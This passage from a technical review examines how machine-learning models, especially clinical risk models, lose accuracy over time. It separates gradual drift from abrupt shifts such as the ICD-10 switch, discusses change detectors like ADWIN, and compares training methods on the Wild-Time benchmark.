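These losses are large for so short a period, and some may come from the switch to live data rather than from ageing, because inputs that are complete in stored records can arrive late or not at all when a model runs in real time. But a one-off switch would not explain why the scores kept falling after six months. Kopanitsa found that calibration was worse when more inputs were missing or late, while changes in patient demographics had no consistent relation to it. Calibration and data completeness both worsened over the same months, so the association does not prove that missing data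 caused the drift. The systems are anonymous, so the results are hard for others to check.

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. For the one that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days, it reports how many flagged patients staff must screen to find one true case. The monthly median was 19 in the first year and jumped to 136 in February 2021, though it was still 22 in the original group of patients. The overall figure rose because the hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader group, not because the model had suddenly aged.

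The other model predicts readmission within 30 days. The ratio of actual to predicted readmissions showed no significant trend for two and a half years, then may have begun to fall in the last year of the study. Davis, Walsh and Matheny point out that a falling ratio could mean the model was becoming miscalibrated or the hospital was getting better at preventing readmissions.

### When treatment changes the outcome

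A useful model can appear to lose accuracy because people act on its output. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* predicts this for T-MACS, a diagnostic model already in use, because those actions change both the mix of patients and the relation between predictors and outcomes.

Suppose doctors now treated everyone in the high-risk group among the same 1,000 training-year patients, and this prevented half of the group's 120 expected cases. The group's observed risk would fall from 60% to 30%, so the model would seem to overpredict that group's risk by a factor of two. AUROC would fall from 0.825 to 0.733, a slightly larger drop than Guo and colleagues measured for sepsis. The model's estimates of risk without treatment would still be as accurate as before.

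This may account for part of the drift in the live systems. The two whose slopes fell most, for deterioration and sepsis, are the two that prompt staff to respond to high-risk patients. Treating those patients effectively would lower the slope. But alerts could also raise it, because they may lead staff to diagnose sepsis they would have missed, or to move a patient to intensive care, which is the outcome the deterioration model predicts.

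Ordinary outcome data cannot distinguish between these explanations. A tester needs to know which patients received treatment because of the prediction, or needs a comparison group whose doctors did not see the prediction. Without that information, retraining can make a good model dangerous. If treatment prevented 90% of the cases in the high-risk group, only 12 of its 200 patients (6%) would have the outcome, compared with 20% of the untreated medium-risk group. A model retrained on those records would rank the patients who most need treatment below the medium-risk group, and doctors who trusted it would stop treating them.

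## Telling gradual drift from an abrupt shift

A single dataset may contain both gradual drift and an abrupt shift. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) used insurance claims from US patients with coronary artery disease to predict who would later have heart failure or a stroke. They trained a neural network on patients assessed up to the end of 2013 and tested it month by month on patients assessed later. AUROC fell slowly for almost two years, then sharply from October to December 2015.

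### The switch to ICD-10

On 1 October 2015, US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, which has about five times as many diagnosis codes. To account for this, Lee and colleagues converted every ICD-9 code to ICD-10 with the official conversion tables. They also kept only the first three characters of each code, which give the broad category of disease, but AUROC still fell.

One reason is that the conversion is imperfect. About 27% of the diagnosis codes convert only in a convoluted way, and 3% have no counterpart. Another reason is that a conversion table cannot correct for a change in how people use the codes. After the switch, some categories, including chronic ischaemic heart disease, appeared about twice as often or more. The disease can't have become twice as common so suddenly, so the recording must have changed.

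The timing also suggests that the change in the inputs caused the sharp fall, rather than the change in the outcomes. The models predict a diagnosis 90, 180 or 360 days ahead, so outcomes were already coded in ICD-10 for patients assessed from July 2015 at the latest. The sharp fall came only when the new codes reached the inputs.

Even this break took three months. Patients assessed in late 2015 had about 20 visits on record, most of them probably from before the switch, so the share of new codes in their histories grew each month. Chance may also have shaped the curve. The heart-failure data include only about 570 to 1,000 patients a month for that period, depending on how far ahead the model predicts. With so few patients, chance alone can move a monthly AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05 in either direction.

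### A new record system in 2008

An earlier abrupt shift occurred in 2008 at the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the true year of care for 21,877 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, an older version of the database. They predicted death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of measurements. When the hospital replaced its record software in 2008, every measurement received a new item number. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model that was trained on the older records and identifies its inputs by item number would therefore lose its heart-rate input and treat item 220045 as an unknown measurement.

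Nestor and colleagues compared the 181 raw items with 68 expert-defined groups. All measurements in a group use the same units, and one group contains both heart-rate items. They retrained each model every year on all earlier data and tested it on the next year. The last two columns show the largest fall in AUROC relative to the first test year. LSTM and GRU-D are recurrent networks, and GRU-D has built-in handling of missing values.

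| Model | Average AUROC, raw items | Average AUROC, grouped | Largest fall, raw items | Largest fall, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With yearly retraining on the raw items, most models recovered slowly, and GRU-D began to improve only after about two years of new data. A likely reason is that old records outnumbered new ones. The first retraining after the switch used about one year of records from the new system and seven from the old. The random forest scored 0.82 on a random split of the same raw data, with no sign of the break.

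### Plot the scores at the finest resolution

The first step in diagnosing a fall in accuracy is to plot the scores for the shortest periods the dates allow, because longer periods can make an abrupt drop look gradual. If a model is right 90% of the time in every month up to September 2015 and 80% in every month from October, averaging the monthly scores by year gives 90% for 2014, 87.5% for 2015 and 80% for 2016, which looks like a gradual decline.

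| Length of test period | Successive scores (%) |
|---|---|
| One month | August 90, September 90, October 80, November 80 |
| One year | 2014: 90, 2015: 87.5, 2016: 80 |
| Three years | 2011–2013: 90, 2014–2016: 85.8, 2017–2019: 80 |

The three-year scores look like a steady decline, although the data changed only once.

Scores from shorter periods are noisier because each period contains fewer examples. With 100 examples a month, the difference between the September and October scores has a standard error of about five points, so the ten-point jump would be just detectable but a three-point jump would not. A tester with few examples can use longer periods, as long as none of them spans a date when something is known to have changed.

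The three-year row matches the periods in *Wild-Time*'s two hospital tasks. The switch to ICD-10 falls inside the first test period, 2014–2016, 21 months into the 36-month period. Yao and colleagues describe all the input codes as ICD-9, but they count 57,490 admissions in 2017–2019, after the switch, so they can't have dropped the admissions recorded in ICD-10. Either they converted the newer codes back to ICD-9, or the inputs mix ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes, all labeled ICD-9. In the second case, most codes in the last period would be unknown to the model.

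The scores could result from a slow decline, a break in October 2015 or a mixture of the two. Readmission accuracy is 73.0% in the training period and, calculated from the published average and worst scores, about 63.2% and 59.5% in the two test periods. Anyone with access to MIMIC-IV could check which occurred by counting how many of each period's codes also appear in the training data.

Whether a shift is gradual or abrupt affects what the benchmark measures. Yao and colleagues set out to include only gradual shifts, but they acknowledge that some sudden ones remain and that they could not identify the causes. The 2008 software change is not one of the causes, because their data come only from the newer record system.

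### Compare adjacent periods

The next step is to check the train-test matrix for one pair of neighbouring periods that differ much more than the others. Under gradual drift, scores fall steadily with distance from the diagonal. A single break splits the matrix into blocks, because models trained before the break score about equally well on every period before it, then drop to about the same lower score on every period after it.

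Averaging by time gap hides these blocks. Suppose a tester trains one model on each of six years, and the data change once, between the third year and the fourth. Each model scores 90% on years from its own side of the break and 80% on the others. When each model is tested on the following year, one of the five train-test pairs crosses the break, so the average is 88%. At a gap of two years, two of the four pairs cross it, and the average is 85%. At three years, all three pairs cross it, and the average is 80%. Starting from 90% at a gap of zero, the averages fall by more with each added year, which looks like decay that speeds up with age.

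Thomas and colleagues plot the excess loss of their language models in this way, among others. Such a curve can be smooth even if the underlying web text changed abruptly.

An abrupt shift at the training cutoff needs particular care. Yao and colleagues excluded from *Wild-Time* a drug-discovery task, predicting how strongly a drug binds to a protein, because performance dropped suddenly in 2017. A model trained on data from 2013 to 2016 scored 0.357 on average from 2017 to 2020, compared with 0.724 for the mixed-split model, which also trained on later data. In the worst year the scores were 0.244 and 0.710. The later data were clearly learnable, unless the mixed-split model was scored on its own training examples.

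These scores alone do not show that 2017 was an unusual year. It was also the first year after the cutoff, when text classifiers can lose much of their accuracy even without an abrupt shift. Yao and colleagues chose their split dates to maximise the drop, which would tend to place the cutoff just before a bad year. However, the number of records rose by 78% between 2016 and 2017, so the contents of the database may have changed. A model with a 2014 cutoff would provide a better test. If it did well through 2016 and then failed, the cause would be something specific to 2017, whereas a failure in 2015 would be due to the step beyond the training data.

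### Look for a dated cause

A tester who finds a jump should look for an event that could explain it, such as new software, a new code list or a change in how the data were collected. Simple counts that involve no model often give the clearest evidence. When Common Crawl widened its coverage in 2017, for example, the number of distinct websites doubled in one of the three collections Thomas and colleagues studied and tripled in the other two. In the insurance claims, counting how often each code appeared would have revealed the switch to ICD-10 within weeks.

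Almost any jump in scores will fall near some event, so a matching date is weak evidence that the event caused it. The evidence is stronger if the tester lists the candidate dates before looking at the scores and predicts which inputs each event should affect. It also helps to compare groups that experienced the event at different times. For example, if a software change caused the drop, two hospitals that made the change in March and September should see their scores fall in those respective months.

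Even a real event may not make a model outdated. In Zhou and colleagues' data on hospital patients with COVID-19, the older models' AUROC rose and fell roughly in step with that of newly trained ones, so most of the movement came from changes in how hard the patients' outcomes were to predict, which retraining would not have removed. By contrast, the older image–text models tested by Garg and colleagues were out of date on captions about COVID-19.

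### Sharp falls without a sharp change in the data

A model can also fail suddenly when its data change slowly. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, ran four kinds of model on 32 datasets: ridge regression (a linear model), random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. For each combination they simulated thousands of deployments on random dates. Each model trained on one year of data, and they compared its error some days later with its error at the start:

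relative error = MSE(t₀ + age) / MSE(t₀)

MSE is the mean squared error and t₀ the date of deployment. They found several shapes of decay:

- gradual growth in error, no faster than a straight line and sometimes with temporary recoveries;
- "explosive" growth after a long period of good performance;
- a growing spread, in which the typical error stays low but the worst errors get worse;
- a yearly cycle, in which the error rises and falls with the season.

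The paper is best known for reporting degradation in 91% of cases, which means about 116 of its 128 pairings of a model with a dataset, not 91% of AI models in use. The pairings are far from independent. Each dataset is paired with four kinds of model, and fifteen of the datasets record flight delays at US airports while eleven record share prices. Vela and colleagues give no numerical criterion for what counts as degradation. They also chose datasets with no abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, so the 91% figure cannot be used to estimate how common abrupt shifts are.

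On one dataset, a neural network predicted well for a year and then failed, while ridge regression stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift does not fully explain degradation and that its causes lie in the models. The choice of model clearly matters, but a fixed model's expected error can't change unless the data do. Their screening checked the target for abrupt changes, so it could have missed slow trends and changes in the relation between inputs and target.

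A slow trend can cause an explosive failure. A decision tree trained on share prices between $50 and $80 can never predict a price above $80. If the price then rises by $1 a month, the tree's predictions may be good until the price passes $80, after which its squared error grows monthly as 1, 4, 9, 16. A linear model can follow the trend and may show no decay. Running a second, simple model on the same data is therefore a useful check. If only one of the two fails, an event that changed the data is a less likely explanation.

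A model's error can also vary with the seasons. When Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a year, its error followed a much stronger yearly cycle. A tester with only the autumn scores might take the rising part of that cycle for gradual drift or even an abrupt shift. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier avoids this mistake.

### Running a change detector

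A change detector decides by a fixed rule whether scores have moved more than they should. The Drift Horizon, proposed by Iovine and colleagues, uses a cumulative sum. With R(i, i+h) for the score of model i after h periods, as a fraction between 0 and 1, the sum starts at S₀ = 0 and grows by

S_h = max(0, S_{h−1} + |R(i, i+h) − R(i, i)| − ε)

A running sum grows each period by the distance between the model's current score and its starting score, minus a small allowance ε for random variation. The horizon is the first h at which the sum exceeds a threshold λ. In the invented example below, both models start at 90%, ε is 0.02 and λ is 0.15. Iovine and colleagues use the same λ for satellite images.

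| Year | Gradual decline, score (%) | Sum | Sudden drop, score (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| 2 | 86 | 0.02 | 90 | 0 |
| 3 | 84 | 0.06 | 90 | 0 |
| 4 | 82 | 0.12 | 78 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.20 | 78 | 0.20 |

Both models have a Drift Horizon of five years, so that measure cannot distinguish gradual drift from an abrupt shift. The difference appears in the yearly sums, which grow from the second year for one model and stay at zero until the fourth year for the other.

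The formula also counts improvements as drift, because it uses the absolute difference. It compares a model with its own starting score rather than with an aligned model, so harder test data can trigger it even if the model has not aged. On the satellite images, one of the ten fine-tuned models crossed the threshold after two years and another after six. The other eight did not cross it during the six-year test. Iovine and colleagues enter those eight as seven years and report an average of 6.4 years, so the average does not estimate how long the models lasted. They describe the horizon as marking statistically significant change, but they chose λ by judgement, so the method's false-alarm rate is unknown.

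Older detectors based on cumulative sums share that problem. *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (2017) notes that two of them, CUSUM and Page-Hinkley, depend on a threshold set by the user, who must balance false alarms against missed drifts.

#### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", derives its threshold from the amount of data. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users need not guess in advance how fast their data change, and they prove limits on its rates of false alarms and missed changes. It works as follows:

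1. Keep a window of recent results, for example 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one.
2. After each new result, try the possible ways of splitting the window into an older part and a newer part.
3. If the two averages differ by more than the threshold for that split, signal a change and discard the older part.

If the parts contain n₀ and n₁ results, the threshold is

√( ln(4(n₀ + n₁)/δ) / 2m ),  where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

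A smaller δ means fewer false alarms and slower detection. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the same formula but calls m the harmonic mean of the two lengths. The ordinary harmonic mean is twice as large as the m above, so using it would make the threshold about 30% too low and cause extra false alarms.

The formula shows why ADWIN detects jumps faster than gradual changes. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the window holds 2,000 predictions with an error rate of 10%. If the rate jumps to 40%, the difference passes the threshold after about 80 more predictions, compared with about 1,080 if it jumps to only 20%. If the rate instead climbs by one percentage point per thousand predictions, ADWIN needs a window of about 10,700 predictions, by which time the error rate has risen by almost 11 points. *FLAME* (2024), a study of drift in machine-learning deployments, likewise describes abrupt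 changes as detectable from a few samples and gradual ones as needing a long window.

The sequence of alarms can help distinguish gradual drift from an abrupt shift, which a single alarm cannot do. After an abrupt shift, ADWIN should discard the old data quickly, and its window should then grow again without further alarms. Under gradual drift, the alarms should continue. *Data stream mining for predicting software build outcomes using source code metrics* (2016) also uses the alarms to update the model, by removing the parts of a decision tree that represent outdated patterns.

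In theory, ADWIN copes well with abrupt changes. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that when the data change abruptly M times in T steps, the expected total error between ADWIN's average and the true one grows no faster than √(MT), apart from logarithmic factors, whatever the size of the changes. Changes too small to detect do little harm to the estimate. Real data, especially seasonal data, may not meet the assumptions behind such guarantees. *FLAME* reports that KSWIN, a related detector that compares whole distributions, gives many false alarms when used with a large window on periodic data.

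### What the difference means in practice

With gradual drift, scores start to fall before the loss is large, so a team has some warning. An abrupt shift can cause a large loss without that warning, and the scores may show it late. In the insurance data, outcomes take at least 90 days to arrive, so a detector that monitored prediction errors could not have responded to the October 2015 switch until about the end of the year, or until autumn 2016 for the models that predict 360 days ahead. A team could have counted the incoming codes without waiting for outcomes. The date of the switch was also public in advance, so a calendar of planned changes would have given better warning than any detector.

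Past trends help with forecasting only if the drift is gradual. Yao and colleagues give this as a reason for leaving sudden shifts out of their benchmark. A trend line through the insurance model's scores up to September 2015 would have missed the fall in October. After a sudden fall, a trend line can also predict too low a score. A straight line fitted to the yearly scores in the invented example (90%, 87.5% and 80%) predicts about 76% for 2017, but the model will still score 80% if nothing else changes.

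Old data usually lose their value slowly under gradual drift, so last year's examples are still useful for training. After an abrupt shift, a team may have plenty of data from before the break and very little from after it. For predictions 360 days ahead, Lee and colleagues had 26,408 training patients from before the ICD-10 switch and 1,706 from the three months after it. They gave more weight to the older patients whose codes most resembled those of the newer ones. This raised accuracy on patients assessed from 2016 onwards by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points across four kinds of network and three prediction windows.

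The older data had some value even without the new weights. Models trained only on patients from before the switch were right for 53% to 64% of the later patients, compared with 50% for guessing. The lowest scores were for predictions 360 days ahead, which may be a hard task with any training data.

The two hospital examples also suggest that a code mapping is enough when the old and new codes stand for the same measurement. A heart rate is the same measurement whether its item number is 211 or 220045, so putting both numbers in one group restores most of the performance the model lost. A diagnosis code depends on how staff classify an illness, and a new code list can change that. After Lee and colleagues mapped the codes to consistent names, the codes' frequencies were still inconsistent. A team can test a mapping by checking whether the frequency of any mapped input jumps on the date of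 the switch. If one does, and the underlying condition can't have changed that fast, the mapping is incomplete.

How a mapping is made matters too. Nestor and colleagues also tried grouping items automatically by matching their descriptions to a standard medical vocabulary. This helped logistic regression and GRU-D to some extent, but the random forest and the LSTM did not recover.

### Gradual self-training

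A model can sometimes follow gradual drift without new labels. In gradual self-training, the model labels a batch of slightly newer data, a new model trains on those labels, and the new model labels the next batch. Kumar, Ma and Liang tested this on the yearbook portraits in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020). They used 2,000 labelled portraits from 1905 to 1935, 14,000 unlabelled ones from 1935 to 1969, and 2,000 test portraits from 1969 to 1973. At each step they discarded the 10% of portraits the model was least confident about.

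| Method | Accuracy on 1969–1973 portraits (%) |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.3 |
| Self-training directly on the test period's portraits | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled portraits at once | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training, in date order | 83.8 |

All four methods start from the same labels, and the last two use the same unlabelled portraits, so the gain from 78.9% to 83.8% comes from using those portraits in chronological order. The 83.8% is still well below the 98% that the original model scores on portraits from its own period, although some of that gap may be because the later portraits are harder to classify.

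A model that retrains on its own labels can follow gradual drift but fail after an abrupt shift. Suppose one class has values near 0 and the other has values near 4, so the model learns to put the boundary at 2. If both classes move up by 1 each year, they are at 1 and 5 after one year, and the old boundary still labels every example correctly. Retraining on these labels moves the boundary to 3, which will still separate the classes after the next year's move. If the classes instead move up by 3 in a single jump, to 3 and 7, the old boundary puts every example in the upper class, and retraining on those labels doesn't correct the mistake.

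Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this. Each shift must be smaller than the margin, the distance the model keeps between its boundary and the examples, which is 2 in this example. In their bound, each step can multiply the previous error by

2 / (1 − shift/margin)

The factor is 4 when the shift is half the margin, and it grows without limit as the shift approaches the margin. The guarantee also assumes that the share of each class stays the same.

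The margin explains why gradual self-training needs both regularisation and definite labels. Regularisation is a constraint that stops the model from fitting its own labels without moving the boundary. The labels must be definite because a model already matches its own probabilities, so training on them would not change it. In a separate run on the portraits, gradual self-training scored 82.6% with both, 80.1% with probabilities as labels and 76.5% without regularisation.

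In practice, a moderate number of steps often works best, although a bound that multiplies at every step implies that more steps are always worse. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound in which errors add up instead. With T steps, n unlabelled examples per step and an average distance Δ between successive batches, the final error is at most the starting error plus terms that grow with TΔ and T/√n and a term that shrinks as nT grows. Each jump is large if there are too few steps, and labelling mistakes accumulate if there are too many. In their experiments, including those on the portraits, the error first fell and then rose as they added steps. TΔ is the length of the path the drift takes, so by this bound a fashion that changes and then reverts is harder to follow than the distance between its start and end would suggest.

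Gradual self-training can fail even when the overall data change smoothly. Kumar and colleagues also tested the method on images of handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees. When each batch contained slightly larger rotations than the last, gradual self-training reached 87.9% accuracy. They then kept the same start and end points but made each batch a mixture of nearly upright digits and digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, with the share of rotated digits growing from batch to batch. Accuracy was 33.5%, compared with 33.0% for self-training directly on the final batch. Although the mixture changed gradually, the model had no digits at intermediate angles to learn from.

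The same could happen if the hospitals in a network changed their record software one at a time. The network's average score would decline gradually over months, even though each hospital's data changed in a single jump. Plotting each hospital's scores separately would reveal the jumps, and mapping between the old and new item numbers would work better than self-training.

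## Training methods meant to hold accuracy over time

A team that can't get new labels quickly can try training on its old data with methods meant to keep the model accurate for longer. Researchers have tested many such methods, and none beats standard training on every kind of data. Some methods published since 2025 do better than those tested in 2022, but on some tasks most of their gain comes from training on the newest labelled examples last.

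The methods differ in what they need besides labelled past data.

| Method | What it does | Further needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant learning | Favours patterns that hold in every past period | Dates |
| Sequential fine-tuning, EWC | Trains on past periods in date order | Dates |
| Weight averaging | Averages several versions of a model | Dates, if the versions come from different periods |
| Extrapolation | Predicts a model's future weights from its past ones | Dates |
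| Pretraining on health records | Learns general patterns from patients' histories | Unlabelled past records |
| Unsupervised adaptation | Makes the model represent old and new data alike | Unlabelled new data |
| Continued pretraining | Trains the language model further on recent text | Unlabelled new text |
| Time vectors | Adds and subtracts the weights of models from different years | Dates and unlabelled new text; in the published test, also new labels for tuning |

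Gradual self-training also needs unlabelled new data.

### Invariant learning

Invariant learning divides the training data into groups and looks for patterns that hold in all of them. Yao and colleagues formed the groups with a sliding window of time. For headlines from 2012 to 2015, a two-year window gives three overlapping groups: 2012–2013, 2013–2014 and 2014–2015. In general, T periods and a window of L periods give T − L + 1 groups. They adapted three methods to these groups:

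- CORAL penalises differences between groups in the mean and covariance of the features, the numbers a model computes from an input before it classifies it.
- IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features for which the same final classifier is the best one in every group.
- GroupDRO minimises the loss in the worst group, maxᵍ Lᵍ(θ), where standard training minimises the average loss.

All three methods assume that past patterns will continue. If long hair indicated a female student in every window up to 1970, nothing in the training data would lead an invariant method to discount hair length, even though more boys would soon grow their hair long. CORAL has another problem when the label mix changes. If the share of Republican tweets falls from two-thirds in one window to one-third in the next, the average features should differ, and penalizing that difference may remove information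 that separates the parties.

Mixup and LISA are related methods that blend training examples. Mixup trains on weighted averages of pairs of inputs and their labels. LISA blends inputs that share a label, and the version in *Wild-Time* ignores dates.

### Training in date order

Sequential fine-tuning trains on the oldest period first, continues on the next one, and stops at the cutoff. The newest examples therefore have the most influence on the final weights, but the model may forget what it learned earlier. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) limits forgetting by adding a penalty to the loss on each new period:

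L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the earlier periods, and Fᵢ estimates how much the model's earlier predictions depended on that weight. Synaptic Intelligence (SI) uses a similar penalty. A-GEM stores old examples (1,000 in this test) and adjusts each update to avoid raising the average loss on them.

Preventing forgetting is a different aim from predicting well on later data, because a model could stay perfectly accurate on data from the 1930s and still predict poorly on data from the 1980s.

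### Thirteen methods on *Wild-Time*

Yao and colleagues compared these methods with standard training, two methods that learn image features without labels (SimCLR and SwaV), and stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the weights from several points in one training run. The table gives the average score on data from after the cutoff, with the standard deviation across three seeds in brackets. Scores are accuracy for every task except deaths, which uses AUROC × 100.

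| Method | Portraits | Satellite | Readmission | Deaths | Headlines | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.5 (6.2) | 54.1 (0.3) | 61.3 (3.5) | 72.9 (9.0) | 70.4 (1.2) | 45.9 (1.0) |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 82.0 (1.5) | 44.2 (0.6) | 62.2 (3.7) | 63.4 (1.9) | 69.6 (0.1) | 50.3 (0.4) |
| EWC | 80.1 (0.2) | 44.0 (0.7) | 66.4 (0.1) | 62.1 (1.5) | 69.4 (1.0) | 50.4 (0.1) |
| SI | 78.7 (3.8) | 44.3 (1.0) | 62.6 (3.3) | 61.8 (0.6) | 70.5 (0.3) | 50.2 (0.4) |
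| A-GEM | 81.0 (1.4) | 44.1 (0.7) | 64.0 (0.1) | 61.8 (0.3) | 70.2 (0.5) | 50.3 (0.4) |
| CORAL | 77.5 (2.2) | 49.4 (0.4) | 57.3 (4.5) | 78.0 (2.6) | 70.1 (0.6) | 42.3 (0.6) |
| IRM | 80.5 (3.5) | 45.0 (1.2) | 56.5 (3.4) | 76.2 (6.3) | 70.2 (1.1) | 35.8 (0.9) |
| GroupDRO | 77.1 (1.7) | 43.9 (0.6) | 56.1 (4.4) | 76.9 (4.7) | 69.5 (0.5) | 39.1 (0.5) |
| Mixup | 76.7 (1.4) | 53.7 (0.5) | 58.8 (4.0) | 73.7 (7.8) | 71.2 (1.2) | 45.1 (0.7) |
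| LISA | 83.7 (4.6) | 52.3 (0.4) | 56.9 (1.0) | 76.3 (8.9) | 70.0 (0.6) | 47.8 (0.5) |
| SimCLR | 78.6 (2.7) | 44.8 (0.2) | – | – | – | – |
| SwaV | 78.4 (1.9) | 44.9 (0.8) | – | – | – | – |
| SWA | 84.3 (3.1) | 54.1 (0.2) | 59.9 (5.5) | 69.5 (1.6) | 71.0 (0.1) | 44.4 (0.8) |

No family of methods is better on every dataset. The invariant methods have higher averages than standard training when predicting deaths but score 4 to 10 points lower on arXiv titles. SWA scores highest on portraits but does not improve on standard training for satellite images.

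Several apparent gains could be due to chance. For two methods with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over three seeds each, the standard error of the difference in their averages is √((s₁² + s₂²)/3).

| Method and task | Difference from standard training | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| SWA, portraits | +4.8 | 4.0 |
| CORAL, deaths | +5.1 | 5.4 |
| EWC, readmission | +5.1 | 2.0 |
| Mixup, headlines | +0.8 | 0.9 |
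| Sequential fine-tuning, arXiv | +4.4 | 0.6 |
| Sequential fine-tuning, satellite | −9.9 | 0.4 |

With so few runs, a difference needs to be roughly three or four standard errors to be convincing. Only the last two rows meet that threshold. The table of scores also allows 64 comparisons with standard training, so a few large differences would appear even if no method worked.

#### Why date order helped on arXiv and hurt on satellite images

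Yao and colleagues found the same pattern with other networks. Sequential fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.5 to 4.5 points on arXiv titles with two other language models and lowered it by about 7 points on satellite images with two residual networks.

The order of training probably matters on arXiv because so many of the titles are old. A third of the training titles are dated 2007 or 2009, and standard training gives them a third of the weight, while sequential fine-tuning ends on titles from 2016. Methods that protect against forgetting (EWC, SI and A-GEM) made no visible difference, all scoring within 0.2 points of plain fine-tuning.

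The standard arXiv model also trained only briefly, processing 384,000 titles from a training set of just over a million. Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, repeated the comparison with a different split and found 52.4% accuracy both for training in date order and for training on the pooled data. The advantage of date order on arXiv may therefore depend on how long the standard model trains.

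The loss on satellite images did recur in their test, with accuracy of 54.0% against 59.8%. In *Wild-Time*, the sequentially trained model was already ten points behind on held-out images from the training period, so it had learned the task less well rather than lost accuracy faster over time. Eight different methods, from EWC to SimCLR, score between 43.9% and 45.0% on the later satellite images. Scores this close suggest that something shared in the training set-up, such as too few updates, may account for part of the loss.

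The choice of time windows also affects accuracy. When Yao and colleagues switched from overlapping to non-overlapping windows, accuracy on satellite images rose from 43.9% to 48.7% for GroupDRO and from 45.0% to 49.7% for IRM. Both methods were still well below standard training.

### Robust training on hospital records

Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on intensive-care patients, with 20 networks per setting instead of three. They trained all the models on labelled records from 2008–2016 and tested them on patients from 2017–2019. The invariant methods included IRM, CORAL and adversarial learning, in which a second network is trained to predict a patient's period from the model's features while the model learns features that make this prediction hard. The comparison also included GroupDRO.

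CORAL and adversarial learning can match two groups of patients without outcome labels, so they can also match past patients to new ones. In this adaptive version, the researchers added between 100 and 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019.

Neither approach made the models more robust. Some methods did significantly better than standard training and others significantly worse, always by small amounts, and the number of unlabelled patients made no meaningful difference. Tuning the strength of each method on validation data mostly led to settings so weak that the method barely affected training, and stronger settings did not help. By contrast, standard training on data from 2008–2016 beat standard training on data from 2008–2010 by up to 0.049 AUROC, although that gain reflects more data as well as newer data.

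Pretraining has worked better. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023), Guo, Steinberg and colleagues trained networks on the records of Stanford patients to predict the next day's medical codes. They froze each network and fitted a logistic regression to its features, using admissions from 2009–2012. They compared these models with a logistic regression on indicators of which codes and test results each patient had.

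For long stays, the pretrained model lost an average of 1.3% of its AUROC in later years, compared with 4.5% for the simple model. For transfers to intensive care in 2017–2021, the pretrained model lost 3.3% and the simple model lost 8.0%. For readmission, the pretrained model lost more than the simple model (7.3% compared with 4.4%), and its initial AUROC was no higher. Calibration improved on some tasks and worsened on others.

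The pretraining itself seems to matter, because networks of the same design without it generally ranked patients no better. AUROC also rose as the pretraining data grew from 36,000 to 1.8 million patients. But the smallest set covered 2009–2012 and the largest ran to 2019, close to the 2020–2021 test period, so newer records may explain part of the improvement.

### Newer text without newer labels

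Recent unlabelled text is easy to collect, and a team can train its language model further on it before fine-tuning the model on old labels. On the political tweets, this recovered less than a tenth of the accuracy lost by using old labels.

Further pretraining can help for reasons unrelated to dates. In a test by Luu and colleagues, a model trained to label technical terms on abstracts from 1980–1999 scored 57.2 on abstracts from 2010–2016. Further pretraining on scientific text from 1980–1999 raised the score to 66.4, and using text from 2010–2016 instead raised it to 66.8, so nearly all of the gain came from the additional scientific text, whatever its age. A model trained on newer labeled abstracts, without further pretraining, scored 72.5.

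The date of the text did matter on restaurant reviews, the task where old labels did almost no harm. Text from the test year added 4.0 points, while text from five years earlier added 1.8. For news summaries, text from the test period made no difference (29.0 before, 28.9 after). A team that tries this remedy should therefore also try an equal amount of older text from the same source, to find out whether recency is what helps.

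### Time vectors

A model's weights carry traces of the year of its training data. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, define a time vector as the change in weights that fine-tuning on year t produces:

τₜ = θₜ − θ_pre

Vectors from neighbouring years point in similar directions, and their similarity falls as accuracy does. Averaging the vectors from two years can fill a gap between them. On political tweets from 2016–2019, a model fine-tuned on 2015 data had an F1 of 68.9, and one fine-tuned on 2020 data had 69.7. Averaging their vectors gave a model with an F1 of 77.7, compared with 83.4 for models fine-tuned on each test year. This method needs labels from both sides of the gap, so it suits archives but not a deployed model. A fairer comparison would be with one model trained on both years' labels together.

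To reach a future year k from a labelled year j, Nylund and colleagues add the change between two language models, one fine-tuned on unlabelled text from each year:

τₖ ≈ α₁τⱼ + (α₂τₖᴸᴹ − α₃τⱼᴸᴹ)

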